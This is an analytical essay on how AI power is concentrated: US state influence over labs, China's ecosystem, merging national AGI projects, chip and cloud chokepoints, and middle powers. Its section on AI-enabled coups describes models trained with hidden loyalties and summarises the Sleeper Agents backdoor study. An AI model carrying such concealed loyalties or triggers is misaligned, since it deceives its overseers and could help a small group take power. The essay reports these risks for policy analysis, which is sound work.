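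The order rules out compulsory licensing, but the law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the order's voluntary arrangements. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, points out that the Commerce Department banned foreign access to two Anthropic models less than two weeks later. After that, it would be risky for a company to treat a request from Washington as optional.

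The government hasn't published the review framework. It showed a draft to selected companies in August, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a developer would have to limit its own employees' access to a model during the review. That would make theft harder, but fewer people could notice a problem with the model. The public doesn't know which "trusted partners" will get early access, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller laboratories are unhappy about the secrecy. The framework doesn't apply to open-weight models, however, so outsiders keep one way to get good AI.

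In July, Quartz (2026) described a programme called Gold Eagle, under which companies would need Washington's approval before giving partners access to a new model. Quartz cited a CNBC report based on one unnamed source. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said those decisions "rest entirely with the companies". By then, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, so at best the denial was true only of the government's formal powers.

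Independent testing has become weaker too. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to pause its public reports on AI models. The pause wasn't complete, since the centre later published an assessment of China's Kimi K3 with its British counterpart. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's staff were informally answering to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

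Trump has also talked about the government owning part of the AI companies. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters in June (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The idea surprised some of the companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*. Public ownership could give citizens a share of the profits, but it would also give the government a financial reason to protect those companies from competitors.

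It is harder to say how much of this is due to China. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes how the June order came after officials were alarmed by the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to find software flaws. Criminals could also exploit those flaws, so the government would probably have wanted to test such models even without a foreign rival. Rivalry explains the export controls and subsidies better than it explains the testing. The think tank CERRE concludes in *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) that Washington has moved towards state influence over the whole AI industry mainly in the name of beating China, and that this brings American policy closer to the Chinese model.

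Rivalry can also protect companies from their government. When Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." Semafor's technology editor likewise suggested in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) that the June ban could hurt America in its race with China. A government with a rival has to worry that holding its companies back will make it fall behind, so it is more likely to support them and keep their work secret than to slow them down.

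### China has one party and many laboratories

The Chinese Communist Party had great power over technology companies before talk of a race to AGI began in Washington. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to start. The next year they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. Rivalry over AI can't have created this control, but it may have given Beijing new uses for it. For example, Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons.

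American pressure has given the Chinese state a larger role in AI development. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how chip controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, and computing power harder to buy in sufficient quantity. Private laboratories can respond by writing more efficient software, but they can't build a chip industry by themselves. Hugging Face's *China's AI Policies* finds that the Chinese state directs investment in infrastructure and research, encourages private companies to cooperate and channels money through state-owned enterprises. In the United States, by contrast, the state and private companies depend on each other and neither directs the whole effort.

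Yet China hasn't built a single national AGI project. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a congressional committee in April that Beijing is pursuing everything from chips to applications, and that its goal is to improve many industries and services rather than to achieve AGI (Chan, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted attempt to centralise compute, as a state-led AGI project would require. In its five-year plan, published in March, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI.

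Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, want to build AGI, but they work separately and with much less money than their American competitors. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks it must be able to interact with the physical world and doubts that ever larger language models are enough.

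Competition between these laboratories gives Chinese users a choice of models, but it does much less to limit the Communist Party, because none of the laboratories could openly refuse its orders. Counting companies therefore overstates how dispersed power over AI is in China. The count is more informative for the United States, where a developer can still refuse a government order.

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to loosen its safeguards on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon effectively blacklisted the company in February, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. By May the White House was working on guidance that would let agencies get round the blacklisting and use Anthropic's newest models. The company kept its safeguards and stayed in business despite the penalty, but a smaller one might have given in.

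Segal sees the quarrel as a sign that the balance of power between American AI companies and the state is unpredictable. Much depends on which official is in charge. One source told Axios that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was a more reasonable actor than Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had publicly expressed disdain for Anthropic (*Inside the White House's AI power center*, 2026). Such disagreements restrain the government, but they could disappear with a change of staff.

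### One national project or several

A government could go much further and put all its country's frontier AI work into one project. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations, the most important of which was "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. According to MeriTalk, the commission wanted the Pentagon to give AI a "DX" rating, which would make it a top priority for money and resources. It also wanted the government to be able to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The original Manhattan Project put all the work under one general, but this plan could fund several competing companies.

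Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares merging Western countries' efforts into one project with having several, based on the effects on racing, the concentration of power and information security.

A merger would reduce racing between Western companies. The benefit might be modest, because teams inside one project can compete too, and a government could regulate several projects instead of merging them. Forethought also thinks competition sometimes improves safety, since companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

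How a merger would affect the race with China is less clear. A merged project could pool everyone's compute and get further ahead, which would give it more time to slow down later. If five equal companies merged, the project would immediately have five times the compute of each, a level that a single company would take about 16 months to reach at the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year. But bureaucracy could slow the project down, and pausing would be politically difficult if the project's purpose was to beat China. China might also respond, for example by blockading Taiwan or merging its own laboratories.

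Suppose the United States has 70 units of compute and China has 10, and each country divides its compute equally among five laboratories:

| | Largest American project | Largest Chinese project | American advantage | Separate projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country merges | 14 | 2 | 7-fold | 10 |
| Only the United States merges | 70 | 2 | 35-fold | 6 |
| Both merge | 70 | 10 | 7-fold | 2 |

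If China copies the merger, the United States has the same lead as before, and the world has two projects instead of ten. Forethought suggests that China might centralise faster and more efficiently, which would shrink the American lead.

Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power, and it describes three ways this would happen:

- The project would have no Western competitors. It would control more resources, and fewer outsiders would have the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing.
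- The rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI, because the project wouldn't need to sell its best systems to keep up with anyone.
- The project and the US government would become more closely integrated. A president who has to deal with five companies can't be as involved with each as with a single project, so several companies would stay more independent.

A well-designed project could limit these effects, for instance by letting many companies adapt and sell its models or by accepting limits on lobbying. Forethought objects that these would only be policies, which the people running a very powerful project could abandon more easily than they could get rid of competitors.

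Merging AI projects into one might improve information security, because a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government. It would also be a more tempting target. Forethought therefore expects a merged project to protect its models better against ordinary thieves than against China, which has the most skilled spies and would have more reason to use them. A big enough project might be harder to protect than several small ones, since it would have more people and buildings to watch.

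Forethought concludes, very tentatively, that centralising AI development would probably do more harm than good because of the risk from concentrated power. This judgement partly reflects its estimate that the risk of disaster from misaligned AI is below 10%, which is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who thought the risk was 50% might reasonably accept one powerful project if it made such a disaster much less likely.

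Belfield advocates a joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies. He expects frontier training to become too expensive for all but the richest states and companies, so the realistic alternatives are projects run by Big Tech or by single countries. He argues that an allied project could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than either. It would begin with a pilot and gradually absorb the remaining projects. Unlike a purely national merger, it would include allies who could object to abuses that would otherwise stay hidden. But they would need a way to enforce their objections, and the June access ban showed how easily Washington can exclude them when it controls the technology.

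Forethought disagrees with people who support a merger because they think one is coming anyway and should be planned well. If training a model costs each company 100 and the market is worth 250, two companies can share the market equally and each make a profit of 25. High costs would leave room for only one company if the market were worth less than 200. The government can also be heavily involved without merging companies. In December 2025 it brought 24 technology companies together to discuss the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in federal science, as Long (2025) reports in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*.

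### How AI could make a coup easier

The worst result of concentrated power would be a permanent dictatorship. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize control of a country, even one with a long democratic history. A head of government, a general or the head of an AI company might lead the group.

Today, anyone who wants to seize or keep power illegally needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running. The coup attempt by Soviet hardliners in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, and obeyed whoever was at the top, nobody below would be able to refuse.

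AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A company's leader might secretly train a model to serve him, and that model might then pass the loyalty on to the models it helps to build. An army that later bought these models would be arming itself with systems that serve him. Nobody has found a loyalty of this kind in a deployed model, but there is some evidence that one could survive ordinary safety training. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, and found that safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

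The third danger is that a few people could have exclusive access to the best AI. They could use huge numbers of copies to plan a takeover, break into computer systems or develop weapons, while their opponents would have to rely on weaker AI or none.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend building models that refuse to help with coups, letting independent experts check them for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities with several overseers, such as different branches of government. Each of these is harder if a government keeps its AI work secret because of rivalry with other countries. A congressional committee, for example, can't check a model that only a few officials are allowed to see.

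### Whether a foreign rival can protect citizens

Competition between states has sometimes made governments treat their own people better. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and most women over 30 in 1918, during the First World War, when it depended on them as soldiers and workers. In 1952 the US Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial discrimination was helping Communist propaganda. But rivalry with the Soviet Union also led the US government to screen millions of its employees for disloyalty.

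AI could remove the strongest of these incentives. A ruler with automated armies and factories wouldn't need to offer citizens anything in return for fighting or working, and could respond to a dangerous neighbour just by buying more machines. Concern for the country's reputation would remain, but it seems unlikely to stop anyone prepared to stage a coup.

A rival country is also badly placed to expose hidden loyalties in an AI system. Its spies might discover one, but the rival could gain more by exploiting it than by announcing it, and many citizens of the affected country would dismiss an announcement as propaganda. A domestic competitor that found the same flaw would have a reason to publish it and would be more likely to be believed.

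A foreign rival can help counter exclusive access to AI. If China keeps releasing open-weight models that are about four months behind the frontier, American journalists, courts and opposition parties could use them even if their own government kept the best models to itself. A four-month lag matters little for analysing documents or organising a legal challenge, but it could make defending a computer network hopeless if AI were improving very quickly. The government could also restrict the Chinese models. According to Straight Arrow News, the Commerce Department has considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would stop Americans from using their software without a licence. Copies already on people's computers would keep working, but using them might be illegal.

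Another country could do little to reverse a successful coup. If nuclear weapons still protect a state from invasion, as Fearon argues, they also protect whoever seizes control of it. A rival power might prefer a dictator it could bargain with to an unpredictable democracy. It would still have good reason to stop that dictator from conquering other countries, so a second AI power offers more protection to foreigners than to the dictator's own people.

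## The chips, clouds and models that rival programmes share

A country with good laboratories, plenty of money and a determined government can still lose its AI programme if a foreign company stops selling to it. Almost every programme outside China buys from the same few companies, and China still needs some of them.

### Six layers and who controls them

Frontier AI starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Factories use these machines to make chips that other companies design. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of chips that feed data to the processor. A designer such as Nvidia combines processor and memory in an accelerator, the specialised chip that trains and runs AI models. Cloud companies install accelerators in data centres and rent out access to them. Many national programmes then take a base model that someone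 else has trained and adapt it to local languages and needs.

The research firms TrendForce, Counterpoint and Synergy Research estimated the fabrication, memory and cloud shares below for the third quarter of 2025. The accelerator figure is Stanford HAI's for 2026. The last row comes from *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government projects by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

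| Layer | Main suppliers | Share | If supply stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | All of the most advanced machines | Factories can't expand, and slowly run short of parts and servicing |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 71% of contract chipmaking; almost all leading AI chips | No new accelerators once stocks run out |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 57%, 22% and 21% of HBM sales | Nobody can finish new accelerators |
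| Accelerator design | Nvidia (US) | Over 60% of the world's AI compute | Installed chips keep working while everyone else adds more |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (US) | 62% of world spending | Access can end the same day |
| Base models | Meta (US) most often | 14 of the 25 national models with a known base | Installed copies keep working, without new versions |

The closer a layer is to the user, the faster a cut-off works. A chipmaker that can't buy new lithography machines may not suffer for years. In 2020, American rules stopped TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei, which used stockpiled chips for several months before its phone sales collapsed. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of European Union sanctions. Nayara's staff lost their email at once, and Microsoft restored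 it about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court.

The suppliers also depend on each other. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego, which helps the US government claim authority over where ASML may sell them.

### What China can replace

China has its own cloud companies and its own near-frontier models, so a cut-off would hurt it mainly in hardware. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, works around this by exposing each layer of a chip several times on older machines, which is slower and spoils more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that could produce the light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips from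 the machine by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

The best public figure for Chinese accelerator production in 2026 is Huawei's plan, reported by Bloomberg in September 2025, to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips, roughly twice as many as the year before. Each has about 80% of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, so together they would equal about 480,000 H100s. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. Huawei's plan would therefore add about a quarter to China's total in a year when the world's compute was growing 3.3-fold. To keep its share, China would have needed to add the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s.

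That comparison is a little unfair to China, because Huawei and several of its Chinese competitors make other accelerators. But Epoch AI's October 2026 estimates also imply a gap, with China's average chip about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Memory may be an even tighter limit, since the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024 and Chinese companies are still learning to make it in quantity.

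A complete cut-off from the American supply chain would probably leave China with a large AI programme that was falling further behind. No other country could expect to have a large programme without access to that supply chain.

### How trade becomes coercion

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how this kind of dependence becomes power. Many international networks look decentralised but depend on a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can shut others out (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what they do there (the "panopticon effect"). The state also needs laws and officials that let it use that authority. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury searched SWIFT's data for terrorist funding. In 2012 the European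 Union, under American pressure, had SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

Chips are a chokepoint in AI, and cloud companies can see who is renting large amounts of compute. The US rule of November 2026 exempts American cloud companies from some chip licence requirements if they report to the government. These reports give Washington more information about who uses AI abroad.

Farrell's *The Enshittification of American Power* compares American weapons, satellites and the dollar to online platforms, whose owners offer good terms until users can't easily leave, then impose worse ones. Buyers of the full American AI package have reason to worry about the same treatment. But worse terms also hurt the owner, because they give customers a reason to build substitutes, as Huawei did after 2020.

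### From the diffusion rule to case-by-case permission

The United States first restricted AI chip sales to China broadly in October 2022. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that stayed under the limits, and the Commerce Department tightened the limits a year later. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the department extended the controls to most of the world with its AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups:

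- The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely.
- Most other countries had a national limit of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, which they could raise by making an agreement with Washington or buying through approved companies.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained blocked.

The middle group included Poland and Portugal, so the rule treated members of the European Union's single market differently from one another. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

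Nothing as systematic has replaced it. Brookings recounts that in 2025 the government required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and later reversed the requirement. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China its more powerful H200 if the US government got 25% of the revenue. A rule in January 2026 set up case-by-case reviews for such chips and capped sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States. By November the government was tightening controls again, this time on countries and data centres through which Chinese companies could get compute.

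On paper, the diffusion rule was much harsher on countries such as India than the present regime is, but they knew their limit in advance. A government planning a data centre today has to guess whether it will get a deal like Qatar's or appear on the next list of places with a diversion risk. This uncertainty matters a great deal to a programme that needs new chips every year for a decade.

### How independent sovereign AI projects are

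The Sovereign AI Index provides the most detailed evidence on how much national programmes depend on foreign suppliers. Its methodology guide, CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), sets three conditions for including a project. The project must receive government funding or equally concrete support, its stated aim must be to treat domestic AI capacity as a national asset, and it must build infrastructure, a model or a dataset. Where the budget is known, the public contribution must be at least $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data. Compute must be located in the country or region. CNAS excludes the United States and China, and contracts that only buy ready-made AI services.

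An index of sovereign AI projects listed one in January 2023 and 184 by mid-2026, across 67 countries and the European Union (CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View*, 2026). Most are small, and 40% of the countries have only one. The ten biggest spenders account for about 90% of the disclosed money, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds.

About 63% of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so roughly half of all the projects have a known American partner. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects. Abu Dhabi's "sovereign AI cloud", which cost $3.54 billion, is an Oracle cloud region with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. CNAS concludes that building a national data centre to avoid American cloud companies only moves the dependence to another part of the American supply chain.

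CNAS's index undercounts foreign technology. Under its rules, a supplier of critical hardware counts as a partner, yet the entry for A.X K1, a large South Korean model, lists only South Korean partners while recording that SK Telecom trained the model on as many as 1,536 Nvidia chips. Dependence still seems to be falling, since the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026. But if other entries have similar gaps, some of that 37% also rely on foreign suppliers.

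Countries have gained more control over models than over chips or clouds. CNAS counts 21 national models trained from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine a model's answers, while China's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A small model can still suit a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents and got better results than with one of Meta's Llama models.

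Three-fifths of the projects that adapt a foreign model start from an American one. Almost none started from a Chinese model before 2025, but projects in six countries, including Egypt, Singapore and Kazakhstan, now do. A country's choice of base model matters less than its choice of chips, because it can keep using a model it has already downloaded.

### Counting compute by who can cut it off

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, 2025) distinguishes three levels of control over compute: where the data centre is, which country's company runs it and which country's company designed the chips. If a country outside the US has 100 units of compute on its soil, local companies run 30 of them and every chip is from Nvidia, its sovereignty is 100% by location, 30% by operator and 0% by chip designer.

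An earlier census of public clouds by the same researchers found that most countries fail even at the first level. It divided the world into a "Compute North" with chips suitable for developing AI, a "Compute South" with weaker chips suited mainly to running it, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) concludes from this that a country needs some infrastructure before anyone can ask who controls it. In June 2025, the New York Times used the Oxford team's data to count 87 AI computing hubs run by American companies, 39 by Chinese companies and six by European ones. The hubs were in 32 countries, but grouping them by the operator's nationality gives only 1.9 effective actors.

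Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose two percentages: the share of a nation's compute that comes from sovereign sources, and the share of the frontier models available to it that are its own. They compare AI to air power, where a country that buys excellent fighter jets but can't design or build them still relies on whoever sells them. They haven't yet calculated the percentages for real countries, and the results would depend heavily on which of the three levels counted as sovereign.

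The same problem affects the concentration index. Suppose three countries have 65%, 15% and 20% of the world's compute. Counting by location gives about 2.1 effective actors. But if the leader can shut down the third country's data centres, it effectively decides what they may be used for. Counting by control therefore gives the leader 85% and the second country 15%, which reduces the number of effective actors to about 1.3.

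Most chokepoints are less absolute than that. A leader that controls chip sales but not the data centres can only stop the third country from growing:

| What the leader can do to the third country | Leader | Second | Third | Effective actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 15% | 20% | 2.1 |
| Stop new chips, after one year | 76% | 18% | 6% | 1.6 |
| Stop new chips, after two years | 80% | 18% | 2% | 1.5 |
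| Shut down its compute immediately | 85% | 15% | – | 1.3 |

The middle rows assume that world compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and that the other two countries split the growth in proportion to their size. The leader gets most of the way to the result in the bottom row within two years, even with no power over existing machines.

Epoch AI's October 2026 estimates put the effective number between 1.8 and 1.9, but it would drop to 1.2 if Washington could direct the compute of every country except China. That is an extreme case, because some of those countries would resist and American officials can't reach some of the chips. The true figure is somewhere in between, and probably lower for a long dispute than for a short one.

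The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could each stop most production of frontier accelerators. This gives the four states equal power to block new chips, but it doesn't affect the chips already installed, most of which are in the United States. A Dutch or Korean embargo would slow the growth of computing capacity everywhere and leave the United States with its lead.

### When a supplier can push back

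In 2025 China showed that a country under export controls can retaliate effectively. In April it began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth metals and magnets containing them, and some American and European car factories soon had to pause production. In late May the US government ordered makers of chip-design software to stop supplying China. It lifted the order in early July under a deal in which China agreed to speed up its rare-earth exports. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that governments focus too much on chips, cloud and models when the AI buildout also needs energy and other critical inputs. It rates China dominant in connected devices.

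Middle powers own chokepoints too, but would find them harder to use. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and a Dutch embargo would hurt ASML long before it stopped an American laboratory. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj discusses Judith Dada's proposal to combine Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise into one negotiating position. Together these countries would be much harder to dismiss, but Washington could still break up the group by offering one member a better deal.

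Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four routes to more control, each with a serious cost:

| Route | What the country does | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Becomes hard to replace in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands | It has to guess which part will matter, and may lose the company to a foreign buyer |
| Align | Commits to one superpower in return for good access | United Arab Emirates | It has little room if the superpower changes its priorities |
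| Pool | Shares infrastructure and bargains jointly | European Union | Members have to trust and discipline each other |
| Hedge | Mixes suppliers and builds its own systems for critical uses | Japan | It pays more and may make every supplier suspicious |

Chatham House cites Google's 2014 purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind, for around $500 million, as a warning to countries that hope to specialise. Britain had already produced the kind of company it now wants, but let a foreign company buy it.

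The routes don't all combine well. Brookings cites a Reuters report on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI. The letter said that members of Pax Silica, a smaller American-led group for securing AI supply chains, could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Nobody outside the government knows whether the letter was sent. If Washington adopted that position, a country aligned with it might have to give up hedging and pooling.

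Brookings wants middle powers to preserve their options rather than pursue self-sufficiency. They would share what needs scale, such as training runs and compute, and keep national control over applications. They would be able to move their work between cloud providers and would keep open-weight models ready in case they lost access to others. Brookings wants them to concentrate on industrial and physical AI in hospitals, power grids, ports and railways, where a buyer may care more about who controls a system than about its price. The plan would limit the damage from a cut-off without requiring any of them to beat the United States. It offers less protection in general-purpose AI, where the best models give their owners the most power.

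### Leicht and Caffarra on leverage

Anton Leicht's preferred strategy is for allies to become part of the American AI economy. He argues in an interview (Reed, 2026) that cures still need testing and factories, and that Europeans, South Koreans and Japanese are good at owning such bottlenecks. He also describes to 80,000 Hours a related idea called "compute-for-access", in which a country hosts data centres that American laboratories badly need and gets guaranteed access to their models in return.

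Competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) argues in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* that this would trap Europe. She says that profits go to whoever has more bargaining power, and that a manufacturer that rebuilt its factory around one company's model couldn't switch to another. The model would also take in the manufacturer's trade secrets, prices and customer contracts. She doesn't expect contracts to protect Europe for long, and points to the businesses that once relied on fair treatment from American app stores and search engines.

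A bargaining example shows how both could be right. Suppose a European manufacturer and an American AI company can earn 100 together. Alone, the manufacturer could earn 40 with an open-weight model, and the AI company could earn 30 elsewhere. Working together therefore earns them an extra 30, and if they split it equally, the manufacturer gets 55. A few years later, the manufacturer has redesigned its factories around the American model, and switching would leave it with only 10. The AI company has many other customers and could still earn 25 without the manufacturer. If the AI company reopens the contract, an equal split of the extra 65 gives the manufacturer 42.5.

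Caffarra's prediction holds in this example, since the manufacturer's share falls from 55% to under 43%. But the manufacturer gets more than it had at the start if close integration raises joint earnings above 125. If they reach 150, for instance, it gets 67.5. Neither writer has good evidence yet on whether real factories would gain that much.

Data centres can also make a foreign company dependent on the country that hosts them. Once an American company has spent billions on a site in Norway, it can't move the building, and the Norwegian government controls the permits and the electricity. That leverage fades as the chips age, so Norway would have to keep attracting new chips to maintain it.

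Caffarra's comparison with app stores only partly holds. People use an app store because everyone else does, whereas a manufacturer gains little from other manufacturers using the same model. It should therefore find switching easier, provided it has kept its data and software in a form that another model can use. Caffarra and Leicht also disagree less than their tone suggests. Leicht recommends a mix of home-grown models and several import deals, which would give a country some of the alternatives Caffarra says it needs. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about who should own the infrastructure, and Caffarra has the better case for any system a country couldn't do without.

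### Whether middle powers could build a third frontier developer

A joint frontier laboratory would protect its members better than any of these arrangements if it worked. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, gives the most detailed public estimate of what it would take over four years:

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About three million advanced Nvidia chips, in data centres | 275–300 |
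| Payments to keep voters and industry on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Renting compute until the data centres are ready | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| American coding agents, to speed up early research | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht admits that his numbers could be far off, but thinks they are roughly the right size. Spread over four years, the project would cost well under 1% of the European Union's output each year, so rich democracies could afford it. They would still struggle to keep up with American companies. Brookings expects five of those companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, though much of that is for serving customers. Delay is also expensive. Leicht said in June that the price would rise by about $100 billion every six months, which would put it near $600 billion now. Carnegie Endowment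 (2026) estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Leicht's project needs five to six gigawatts, so at that rate each lost year would cost $25 billion to $30 billion.

Compute is a bigger obstacle than money, and Europe's planned gigafactories would supply only part of the compute the project needs. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven, with up to €10 billion of public money. If all seven were built with 100,000 chips each, the number in the original plan, they would provide 700,000 chips, less than a quarter of what Leicht thinks the project needs. Brookings doesn't expect the first to open until about mid-2028.

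Nearly all the chips would also come from Nvidia, so the United States could stop the project by refusing export licences. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would jointly threaten to withhold lithography machines, materials and memory if Washington blocked the chips. He hopes that Nvidia, which needs those supplies, would then lobby for the project. But he thinks the most likely founding members are the European Union, Canada and Australia, since Britain, Japan and South Korea depend too much on American security. Without Japan and South Korea, members could threaten to withhold little besides ASML's lithography machines.

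The talent for a joint project by mid-sized economies exists, at least on paper. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. Some of them left for California long ago, so the project would have to win them back. Leicht budgets $5 million to $8 million a year for each of about 150 senior researchers.

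The governments would then have to run the laboratory together. Leicht wants a company with strong leaders, a senior official from each government to deal with it, and most of the money committed in advance so that no member can withdraw its share. Brookings would give members access in proportion to their contributions and require a supermajority for big spending decisions. It contrasts Airbus, which had its own balance sheet and airlines waiting to buy its planes, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had many members and no product. European public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so they could be the laboratory's first big customers.

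A second-best model can be useful in bargaining, which Leicht overlooks when he argues that a cheaper laboratory a few months behind the frontier would be pointless. He reasons that such a laboratory couldn't keep up if America withheld its best models, and that Europeans could just buy those models if America didn't withhold them. Yet he concedes that Chinese open-weight models already reduce American leverage a little. A joint laboratory several months behind might do the same for governments that won't trust a Chinese model with sensitive work, though it would be useless if the best models were far ahead of it.

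Leicht doesn't expect anyone to build the full project, because few finance ministers would risk $500 billion on a technology they still regard as speculative. The results so far from two mainly national efforts support him. Japan's Noetra, which has 44 investors and is developing models for robots, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, less than 1% of Leicht's figure. South Korea produced eight notable AI models in 2025, which is impressive compared with China's 35, but none matched the best American or Chinese systems.

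Three European announcements this autumn commit nothing close to the money or chips that a frontier laboratory would need. In October the German government agreed to buy more Nvidia hardware, reportedly for hundreds of millions of euros. Researchers quoted in Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026), *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, called the deal sensible but no substitute for European chips and software. In November the French computer maker Bull and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German supermarket group, announced plans for an independent European cloud and AI system (Kelly, 2026, *Bull and Schwarz Digits are teaming up to create a “Franco-German foundation*). On 3 December eight large European companies promised to work together on AI projects, and President Macron said Europe could win the race (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects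 to help EU compete in AI race*).

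## Whether more programmes spread the benefits

Most countries won't build a frontier model or join a project that does. They can still benefit from rival AI programmes through access to AI services, income from selling them, or influence over how they work, and they can have one of these without the others. A farmer in Malawi who gets free crop advice from a Chinese model has access, but no income from the service or influence over it. Norway has access and some income, because its oil fund owns shares in American technology companies, but it can't tell those companies what to build. Competition between programmes mainly widens access, by lowering prices.

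### What extra suppliers do to the price

Economists often analyse markets with few suppliers using a model that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Each supplier chooses how much to sell, taking the others' quantities as given, and the total determines the price. Suppose each unit costs 20 to supply and:

price = 100 − total quantity

If the other suppliers sell R, a supplier that sells q earns (80 − R − q) × q. It earns most by choosing q = (80 − R)/2. When n suppliers all do this, each sells 80/(n + 1), so:

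price = 20 + 80/(n + 1)

Users gain the difference between what the service is worth to them and what they pay, which in this example is half the square of the quantity.

| Suppliers | Price | Quantity | Users' gain | Profit per supplier | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
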